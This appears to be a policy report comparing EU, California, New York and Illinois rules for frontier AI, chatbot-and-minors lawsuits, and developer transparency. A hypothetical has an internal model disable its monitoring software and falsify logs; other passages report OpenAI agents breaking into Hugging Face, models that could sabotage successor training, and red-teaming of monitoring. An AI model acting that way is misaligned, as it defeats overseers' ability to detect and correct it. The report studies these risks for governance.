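The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It sets no revenue threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

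Cooley groups parts of the Act with the California and New York laws because all of them make developers assess and disclose how they manage risk. But the Act also requires developers to reduce systemic risks, whether or not they have made any promises.

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties. The Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted, provides more. Developers must show that they comply with the Act, either by signing the Code or in some other way. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk.

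Under the safety chapter, a signatory must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. In a written framework, it divides each risk into tiers and states which tiers are acceptable. It then tests the model, estimates the risks, and releases the model only if it judges them acceptable. It also brings in independent evaluators, unless it cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Before release, it sends the Commission's AI Office a model report with its results and reasoning.

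The company still decides which risks are acceptable, as it does in California. The difference is that it must justify its decision to a regulator that can demand more information, order safeguards or take the model off the market. The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

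| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Systemic risk presumed over 10^25 operations |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Public | Framework; report on each model | Framework; report on each model; list of large developers | As New York, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; some summaries of frameworks and model reports |
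| Only the regulator sees | Incident reports; internal-use risk summaries | Same | Same | Full framework and model report; incident reports; technical documents |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | As New York | 2 to 15 days under the Code, by type of incident |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
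| Maximum sanction | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | As New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |

### One model under all four regimes

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and releases it in the United States and Europe on 1 March 2028. The training compute is three times the American threshold and thirty times the European one. The company's tests cannot rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon.

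Europe's rules apply first, because the company must notify the European Commission while it is still planning or training the model. Under the EU's Code of Practice, it also sends the AI Office its framework and, before release, a model report. In the United States, it must have a current framework on its website, disclosure statements on file in New York and Illinois, and an auditor hired for the year, but it doesn't need any state's approval to release the model.

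On the day of release, the company publishes a system card that summarises its biological tests and their results. One card can satisfy the laws of all three states, though Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable. If the company's framework promises stronger safeguards after such a result and it releases the model without them, it breaks the law in all three states. If the framework made no such promise and the company was honest about its tests, it would probably not break the state laws, but European law would still require it to reduce the risk.

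A month later, on Monday 3 April, engineers discover that a copy of the model working inside the company has switched off the software that monitors it and falsified the logs. Nobody is hurt, but the company concludes that the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It must tell New York and Illinois by Thursday, and California by 18 April. In Europe this may not count as a serious incident, because the Act's definition depends on harm to people, infrastructure, property or rights. The company would still have to update its model report if the episode undermined its case that the model was safe.

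If thieves had instead copied the model's weights without injuring anyone, the states would not require a report. The Code would require one within five days, because it treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach.

The three states would not publish anything about the deception until their yearly reports, around January 2029, and those reports would not name the company. If the company concealed the episode from all three states and was found out, the maximum penalty for a first failure to report would be $1 million in each state, or $3 million in total. The European Commission could fine the company up to 3% of its turnover, or $60 million, for breaking the European rules.

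In the United States, a company with the same model but only $400 million in revenue would only have to publish the basic facts about the model and report the deception. It would not need a framework or audit, and would face no civil penalty for failing to report. Its main European duties would be the same.

### Is disclosure enough?

Publication changes a company's conduct only if somebody can judge what it publishes, find out whether it is true, and penalize the company if it is false. Critics can point to weaknesses at each stage. Developers define their own thresholds, so outsiders have no common standard by which to judge them. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored poorly, and requiring a company to follow a poor framework does not improve the framework. California and New York do not require anyone independent to check the company's account, and the penalties are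 small for companies of this size.

The duty to comply with one's own framework may even discourage clear promises. An attorney general could enforce "We will not release a model that fails this test" but would have almost nothing to enforce in "We will consider the results carefully", so a company with cautious lawyers might replace the first sentence with the second. New York's requirement for detail discourages such vagueness, but the state laws don't set a minimum for how ambitious a framework must be.

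Defenders reply that nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards work best, and that writing them into law in 2025 might have locked in bad methods. Disclosure produces evidence that later rules can use. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The law requires all of them to report and makes false statements punishable.

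Anthropic, which supported the bill, also argued in its letter to legislators that without a legal requirement, developers might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". A common rule removes the advantage of publishing less than rivals. This argument is strong for disclosure but weaker for safety itself. SB 53 requires developers to keep disclosing how they manage catastrophic risk, but a developer under competitive pressure can still lower its safety standards if it publishes the change and a reason.

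After SB 1047 was vetoed, supporters could also reasonably prefer a weak statute to another veto, particularly since incident reports may give the state reasons to require more of developers.

Whether disclosure is a good first step therefore depends partly on what follows it. Illinois built on California's SB 53 within ten months by adding audits. But New York's legislature, which had already passed a ban on dangerous releases and much higher penalties, gave them up for a text based on SB 53. In Congress, the original FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding audits, while Trahan's proposal would set only a federal minimum and let them continue.

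## Lawsuits and investigations over chatbots and minors

In 2025, families sued AI companies over the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, and state and federal officials opened investigations. Within weeks, companies began changing how their chatbots treat minors, before any court had found them liable or California's new chatbot law had taken effect.

The first prominent case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Character.AI is not a frontier developer, but Garcia also sued Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment, so other companies could not count on that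 defence.

### Meta's internal rules

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document on what its chatbots could say. The document reportedly allowed them to have "romantic" and "sensual" chats with children (Tech.co, *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*, 2025). Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the report.

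On 25 August, 44 attorneys general warned Meta, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies in a letter that they would hold the companies responsible for decisions that harmed children. The letter carried no penalty, but state attorneys general can sue under consumer protection law without new AI legislation.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The day after the letter, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began discussing suicidal thoughts with it. The parents allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his plans and helped him carry them out, according to their lawyers' summary of the case in Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025).

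The family's filing, *Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025), makes seven claims, including wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Unlike negligence, strict liability requires only that a defective product caused the harm, but the court must first accept that a chatbot is a product. The family also argues that a safer design was available. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the suit alleges OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

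The complaint relies heavily on Adam's chat logs. Orlins's newsletter *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, which is critical of OpenAI, reports the family's allegation that the company's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If accurate, these figures are stronger evidence than the 1,275 mentions, because they bear on what OpenAI could have known. The count of mentions would include any replies urging Adam to get help, and OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times.

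OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and blamed Adam's "misuse" of the product, citing its terms of service, which forbid users to seek advice about suicide. It also said that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began at age 11, and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. A jury would have to decide whether Adam would have died without ChatGPT, and whether a company with many teenage users could have foreseen such conversations.

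### The FTC and the Senate

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told OpenAI that he had "serious concerns", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. His office was then reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure its business, which gave him more immediate leverage than the prospect of a fine would have.

On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots, limit their use by minors and make money from users' attention. The FTC can use such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla (2025) cited both the inquiry and Adam's death as reasons for Padilla's chatbot bill, SB 243.

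Five days later, parents testified before a Senate subcommittee. Matthew Raine said a homework helper had "gradually turned itself into a confidant, and then a suicide coach", as quoted in CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots*.

### What the companies changed

| Earlier event | Product change | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2025: Reuters reports Meta's chatbot rules | 29 August: Meta says it is training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers | 15 days |
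| 26 August: the Raines sue OpenAI | 29 September: OpenAI launches parental controls | 34 days |
| 16 September: parents testify in the Senate | 16 September: OpenAI announces age prediction; 20 January 2026: it begins a wide rollout | Same day; 126 days |
| 13 October: Governor Newsom signs SB 243 | 17 October: Meta announces parental controls for its AI characters, to follow in 2026 | 4 days |
| 22 October 2024: Garcia sues Character.AI | 25 November 2025: Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors takes full effect | 13 months |

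OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off features such as memory. OpenAI can alert the parent if it detects signs that the teenager is in acute distress. Its age prediction system estimates whether a person is under 18 from how they use ChatGPT, and applies stricter settings if they probably are.

The gaps in the table do not measure how long the work took, because companies can choose when to announce a change. They have an incentive, for example, to announce one on the day of a Senate hearing. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government. It had probably been working on some of them already, and had announced reminders to take breaks three weeks earlier. Meta probably did not design its parental controls in the four days after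 Newsom signed SB 243.

Character.AI introduced a separate model for minors within two months of Garcia's suit, but let them keep chatting freely for another year. It announced the ban on 29 October 2025, the day after two senators introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors. The company cited recent news reports and questions from regulators.

These changes were also easy to undo. Thubron writes that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, but relaxed its mental health restrictions a month later. Altman said in October that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful to many adults without mental health problems.

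### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often people showed signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Altman had recently said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, which would make these groups about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

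OpenAI worked with clinicians to define each kind of conversation, then estimated how often ChatGPT conversations met the definitions. It warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results. For example, a detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would add 800,000 people, equal to two-thirds of the 1.2 million.

OpenAI also reported that, on a test it designed and scored itself, its latest model gave the desired kind of answer in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who reviewed the model's answers to mental health conversations agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so what counts as a good answer is uncertain.

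The estimates cover users of all ages and do not show how many were minors. They also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people already in distress may turn to it. But they make it harder for OpenAI to argue that conversations about suicide are an unforeseeable use of its product.

### SB 243

Padilla and Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 243 in January 2025, before Adam Raine's death and the report on Meta. Those events gave the bill more public attention, and in September it passed the Assembly 59 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 3.

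Legislators nevertheless weakened the bill late in the session. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments replaced outside audits with self-reporting and required regular reminders that the chatbot is artificial only for users known to be minors. CalMatters (2025) reports that child-safety advocates turned against the bill because they thought these changes conceded too much to the industry. Tech Policy Press lists Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction among the groups that withdrew their support.

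The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. A company that knows a user is a minor must tell them that the chatbot is artificial, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. From July 2027, companies must also report to the state each year how many crisis referrals they made.

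OpenAI praised the law. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called it "basically a Nothing Burger". His group preferred AB 1064, which would have let companies offer companion chatbots to children only if the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harming them, for instance by encouraging self-harm. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, according to Newsday.

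Newsom vetoed AB 1064 the day he signed SB 243. In his veto message, he called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but said the bill must not "effectively ban" the technology for children. His objection has some force, because no company could easily prove that a general-purpose chatbot would never say something harmful. Newsom promised to work on another bill in 2026.

### Adam's Law

Newsom signed the bill, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. The Senate had earlier passed it 39 to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026), and OpenAI publicly supported it (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026).

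Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors but keeps its suicide protocol. A company could avoid the old duties by not finding out how old its users were. The new law requires a company either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections for children (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027.

Companion chatbots will by default limit children to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits, according to the National Law Review. Companies must also assess the risks to children before release, and stop their chatbots from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest in a child or claiming to be conscious. Independent audits, which legislators had cut from SB 243, will be required from 2029.

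The new law has drawbacks. Checking ages may mean scanning faces or identity documents, including those of adults. Critics quoted by CBN call California's new technology laws a "First Amendment nightmare". A company can also avoid most of the law's duties by excluding children, which may be safer for some of them but would deprive others of a useful tool for schoolwork.

### Where the cases stand

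In November 2025, seven more suits followed the Raines'. In January 2026, before Garcia's case reached a verdict, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families. That month the San Francisco Superior Court (2026) heard a request to handle the California cases against OpenAI together, which a judge granted. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases, which the judge paused until a trial judge could take over. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13.

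Most of the early cases involved adults. The lawyers' motion discussed eight cases, of which two involved minors and five alleged wrongful death, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Laws and product changes for children would therefore do little for most of the people in these cases.

By July 2026 there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that the families' cases were still before the San Francisco court on 1 December.

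In one of the newer cases, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and age prediction. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that his parents allege he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that the company never alerted them. OpenAI alerts only parents who have linked their accounts to their child's, so if the allegation is true, either the alert system failed or it did not cover him.

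The states have also acted on their warning. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) says the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The eight suits resemble the states' case against Meta over social media, which Meta agreed in August to settle for up to $17 billion. They also cite the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Attorneys general are thus beginning to use consumer protection law against loss of control, a danger that SB 53 addresses mainly by requiring disclosure.

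### Evidence, remedies and speed

The Raines could point to a death and thousands of words of conversation, which a jury or legislator can understand far more easily than an estimate of catastrophic risk. But they have to prove that the product caused the death, whereas California can penalise a developer under SB 53 for failing to publish a framework even if nobody has been hurt.

Lawsuits can also address serious harm that falls below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. In February 2026, a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people. OpenAI had closed the shooter's account in June 2025 after its systems flagged the account for gun violence. Thirty-seven suits now accuse the company of failing to warn the police, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Some also allege that public relations officials overruled the safety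 team. OpenAI denies this and has asked the court to dismiss the first seven suits, arguing that Canadian courts should hear them.

SB 53 and SB 243 also differ in their remedies. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) explains that SB 53 does not make developers liable for harm that other people do with their models, and that only the attorney general can seek its penalties. Under SB 243, an injured person can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. If a company failed to send a required break reminder to 100,000 known minors, and each could prove an injury, it would owe at least $100 million. AB 316, another California law of 2025, stops a company from arguing in its defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but OpenAI can still argue that Adam misused ChatGPT.

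Damages work poorly as a remedy for catastrophe. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. Suits over individual deaths do not have this problem, and they arise often enough for a company to learn how much it may have to pay for being careless.

The dates support the claim that liability changed products faster than statutes did, with some qualifications. OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued, while SB 243 took almost a year to go from introduction to taking effect. SB 243 does not mention parental controls, and California will first require them in July 2027, 21 months after OpenAI introduced them.

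No court had ordered the companies to do anything in those weeks. The prospect of liability moved them to act, but they also faced other pressures. Meta's first changes followed a news report and a senator's investigation rather than a new lawsuit, and throughout September every company had reason to fear that Newsom would sign AB 1064. Offering parental controls was an easy way to argue that the bill's near-ban was unnecessary. The lawsuits probably made the companies act sooner, but their effect cannot be separated from that of the threatened legislation, which drew on the same deaths.

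## How much developers disclose, and whether it rose

Developers under pressure can change their products, as OpenAI and Meta did for teenagers, or disclose more about their models. In 2025, more developers published safety frameworks, but several of the largest disclosed less than before about how they built their models.

Disclosure can rise on one subject while it falls on another. Five subjects matter here:

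- training data: what the developer trained the model on and how it got the data
- computing power: how much the training took, and on whose hardware
- dangerous capabilities: which tests the developer ran and what it found
- internal use: what the developer's own staff do with its models, including unreleased ones
- effects after release: who uses the model, for what, and with what results

Disclosure can also rise for one audience and not another. If a company starts sending full risk reports to the EU's AI Office but publishes only one-page summaries, researchers who work from published material would miss most of the increase.

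### What companies published in 2025

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have compiled the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers frontier developers and some smaller companies. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it discloses how much computing power it used to train its main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies a mean score of 40.7 points, down from 57.9 for 14 companies in 2024.

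Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public material. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or supply more information, which raised the average by almost ten points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into responding to the index.

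The table gives the percentage of indicators that the five frontier developers satisfied in six areas, with their total scores in the last row.

| | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI | xAI | Mean of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring training data | 25 | 33 | 33 | 8 | 0 | 31 |
| Computing power | 0 | 11 | 22 | 0 | 11 | 26 |
| Risks | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 32 |
| Safeguards in the model | 80 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 37 |
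| Amount and kind of use | 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| Impact | 29 | 29 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 29 |
| Total score | 46 | 41 | 31 | 35 | 14 | 41 |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a good deal about risks and safeguards but satisfied none of the nine indicators on computing power. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, published how much computing power their final training runs took. Because the frontier developers did not publish this figure, the public could not use it to check which models would be covered by the American frontier laws, which apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

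Twelve companies published tests of what their models could do, which help sell the models. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when they released the model. Only IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers could not tell how much of a high score came from memorised answers.

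Companies gave several reasons for withholding information. Google said that exact computing figures, combined with details of a model's design, could help competitors and bad actors work out its methods. Anthropic said the information behind 27 of the indicators was proprietary. Legal risk also gave companies reasons for secrecy. Copyright owners were suing several developers over training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues point out that publishing evidence of a model's risks could also help people who sue over harm. The threat of liability seems to have made companies protect teenagers sooner, but it may discourage disclosure.

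IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a company can disclose almost everything the researchers ask for. But IBM put the total cost of its model at only $10 million, and it sells to businesses that want to know how a supplier built its product. A frontier developer that published the same facts would give away much more to its competitors.

### How much of the fall remains

The headline fall of 17 points exaggerates the change, because the researchers scored a different set of companies in 2025. Nine companies appear in both editions:

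| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Mean | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

The mean for these nine fell by 6.1 points, about a third of the overall drop. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 points and lowered the 2025 mean by a further 8.5. The departure of five companies that had averaged 62.6 in 2024 accounts for the remaining 2.6.

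Some of the 6.1 points may come from a harder test. The researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. In 2024 a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained into the model, so a company that published only that vague description in both years would have lost the point.

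The researchers also gathered information differently for two of the nine companies, Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies often reveal new facts in these reports. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, found that such new information added 14.2 points to the 2024 average score. The average score for the other seven companies fell only from 56.0 to 54.1.

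That fall was small largely because IBM and Writer scored higher, while the other five all scored lower. The mean for the four frontier developers in both editions (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) fell 13.5 points, from 51.8 to 38.3. The harder test probably explains part of this drop, but IBM and Writer improved on the same test.

Facts that companies once published and later withheld are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of computing power for GPT-4, but named no provider for o3. Meta gave the type and number of chips it used for Llama 2, but only the type and total hours for Llama 4. It also published no technical report for Llama 4 and, unlike for Llama 2, no list of permitted and prohibited behaviours.

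GPT-4 and Llama 2 both date from 2023, so these changes happened over two years. The researchers and companies prepared the latest reports in May and June 2025, before California enacted SB 53 and before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. We can therefore infer little from the fall about how companies responded to the new laws. A 2026 edition might show that, but none seems to have appeared by the start of December.

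Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% (14 of 19) in 2024 to 30% (7 of 23) in 2025. Microsoft submitted a report in 2024 but declined in 2025. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

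### Late and missing reports

The index tests whether a company publishes its risk results when it releases a model. In spring 2025, some of the largest developers did not publish theirs at release.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, treating the first release as experimental, and published a model card several weeks later. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the delay led British lawmakers to scrutinise Google, which had publicly committed to releasing such documents. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI published a draft safety framework in February, missed its own May deadline for a final version and published one in August.

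Google's reason is weak, because calling a publicly available model experimental does not make it safer, and outsiders most need the test results in the weeks after release. OpenAI had a better argument, since a model that can do little more than earlier ones may add little risk, but OpenAI alone decided whether that was true of GPT-4.1. SB 53 now removes some of this discretion by requiring a report with every new model above its computing threshold.

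### More frameworks, few specifics

Developers published more about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities in the year's new safety frameworks. But these frameworks contained few firm commitments, and the twelve that Stelling and colleagues graded had a median score of only 18%.

The researchers published quotations and reasons for every score. They took their criteria from industries with decades of practice, so low scores were perhaps to be expected. They therefore calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. It was 54%, three times the median.

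The widest gap was in governance, where the peer ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. Companies can copy governance practices from banks or airlines without any scientific advance, so the newness of AI is a poor excuse for the low scores. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

The frameworks were also weak on three questions that bear directly on catastrophic risk:

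- Most scored near zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. They concentrated on known dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks.
- All scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept. A full answer would give a probability and a severity, for instance a one-in-a-million chance each year of 1,000 deaths. Companies tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" instead.
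- On loss of control, they mostly described research the company hoped to do rather than safeguards it would use.

Many frameworks also said that a company "may consider" an important step such as a pause, which is too vague for anyone to enforce. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better for a company's own planning than for letting others hold it to account. Their scores involve judgement and measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is.

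### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, also publishes an index that grades AI developers. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing (Cumming, 2025). A panel of academics and governance experts examined public material and the survey answers that five of the eight companies submitted, according to Fortune (2025). Few grades were above a C, and every company received a D or an F for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling superintelligence.

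The survey answers count as a small rise in disclosure. Cumming describes them as the first of their kind from the five companies, at a time when fewer companies were cooperating with the Stanford index.

Overall grades for the leading developers hardly changed in a year. Asianet Newsable reported that Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C− in the summer 2025 edition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI received the same grades in the summer 2026 edition, while Google DeepMind rose to a C. xAI fell from a D to an F.

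These grades are a poor guide to whether disclosure rose. They combine transparency with governance and technical risk assessment, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The reviewers also consider conduct unrelated to publishing. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), they flagged the industry's move into military AI as an emerging harm. A company could therefore publish more and still receive a lower grade.

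The institute also has an interest in low grades, because they support its case for binding rules. Its president, Max Tegmark, has complained that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants", according to The American Bazaar. Outside experts do the grading, which reduces the risk of bias, but the institute publishes the index, and categories such as existential safety reflect its own priorities.

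Any bias is more likely to affect how harsh the grades are than which developer comes first. Anthropic also scored highest among the frontier developers in the Stanford index and in the framework scores, although all three assessments rely partly on the same published documents.

### Training data and what a summary can prove

Training data is one of the least transparent subjects in the Stanford index, and new laws should increase public disclosure most in this area. The EU and a California law, AB 2013, both require developers to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues expect the EU's rule to raise scores in later editions of the index.

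Even if a company's score rose, outsiders might still be unable to check what it says. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between describing data and giving access to it. A company describing its data might list the sources and state whether they include personal or copyrighted material. It could give access by letting people ask whether a particular document is in the dataset, showing them samples, or opening the whole dataset.

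A false summary of training data under AB 2013 could easily go undetected. The law requires a company to say whether its datasets include copyrighted material, but that wouldn't tell a novelist whether the company trained a model on her book. Testing the model may not tell her either, because it can learn from the book without being able to reproduce any of it. A regulator would have the same difficulty checking the summary.

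Even an accurate summary may not change how a company collects data. Shen and colleagues compare these summaries to nutrition labels, which also depend on someone checking them and on people acting on them.

### Internal use

Developers increasingly use their most capable models inside the company to write code, generate training data and do AI research. A fault in such a model could do damage before the public has heard of the model. For example, a model that helps build its successor could insert flaws into the code or corrupt the training data.

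In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both cover internal use, but that neither specifies which facts a company must disclose or which of them it must make public.

Developers have volunteered some information. OpenAI said that its researchers used Codex, its programming tool, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Anthropic said that it widely used its Mythos model internally during the later stages of development, and reported an average fourfold gain in productivity among staff who used a preview version. These statements suggest that internal use is extensive, but they don't tell outsiders how well the companies control it. For that, Charnock and colleagues would have developers answer questions such as:

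- What share of the computing power for running models goes to those used internally?
- Do the models work without human direction for minutes, hours or days?
- What proportion of changes to the training system does a human expert review?
- Has the company tried to make its models fool the software that monitors them?

Developers have reasons not to publish all of this. Disclosing a sudden shift of computing power towards internal research could reveal a company's strategy and push competitors to speed up. Details of the monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid it.

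Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outside testers. Anthropic has already tried something similar by letting David Rein, of the testing organisation METR, spend three weeks attacking part of its internal monitoring and security systems. He found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic did not know about and so could not have disclosed in a written summary.

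### Disclosure to investors

American securities law protects investors by requiring companies listed on a stock exchange to describe the main risks to their business in annual reports. In 2025 this applied to Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, but not to Anthropic or OpenAI, which were privately held. A company must also describe its risks in a prospectus before it first sells shares to the public.

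Shareholders can sue over a misleading filing, so a company has a strong reason to mention any danger that might lower its value. But this also encourages lawyers to list every risk they can think of, however unlikely. A company can warn in a filing that its AI might cause harm and lead to lawsuits without disclosing which dangerous capabilities it tested for or what it found. Filings also concern losses to shareholders, which may be much smaller than the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

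## How developers revised their safety commitments

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published more about their models while promising less about how they would handle them. Scores that rate a framework at a single moment cannot show this kind of change. Stelling and colleagues warned that without a list of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker promise.

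### Tracing 710 commitments

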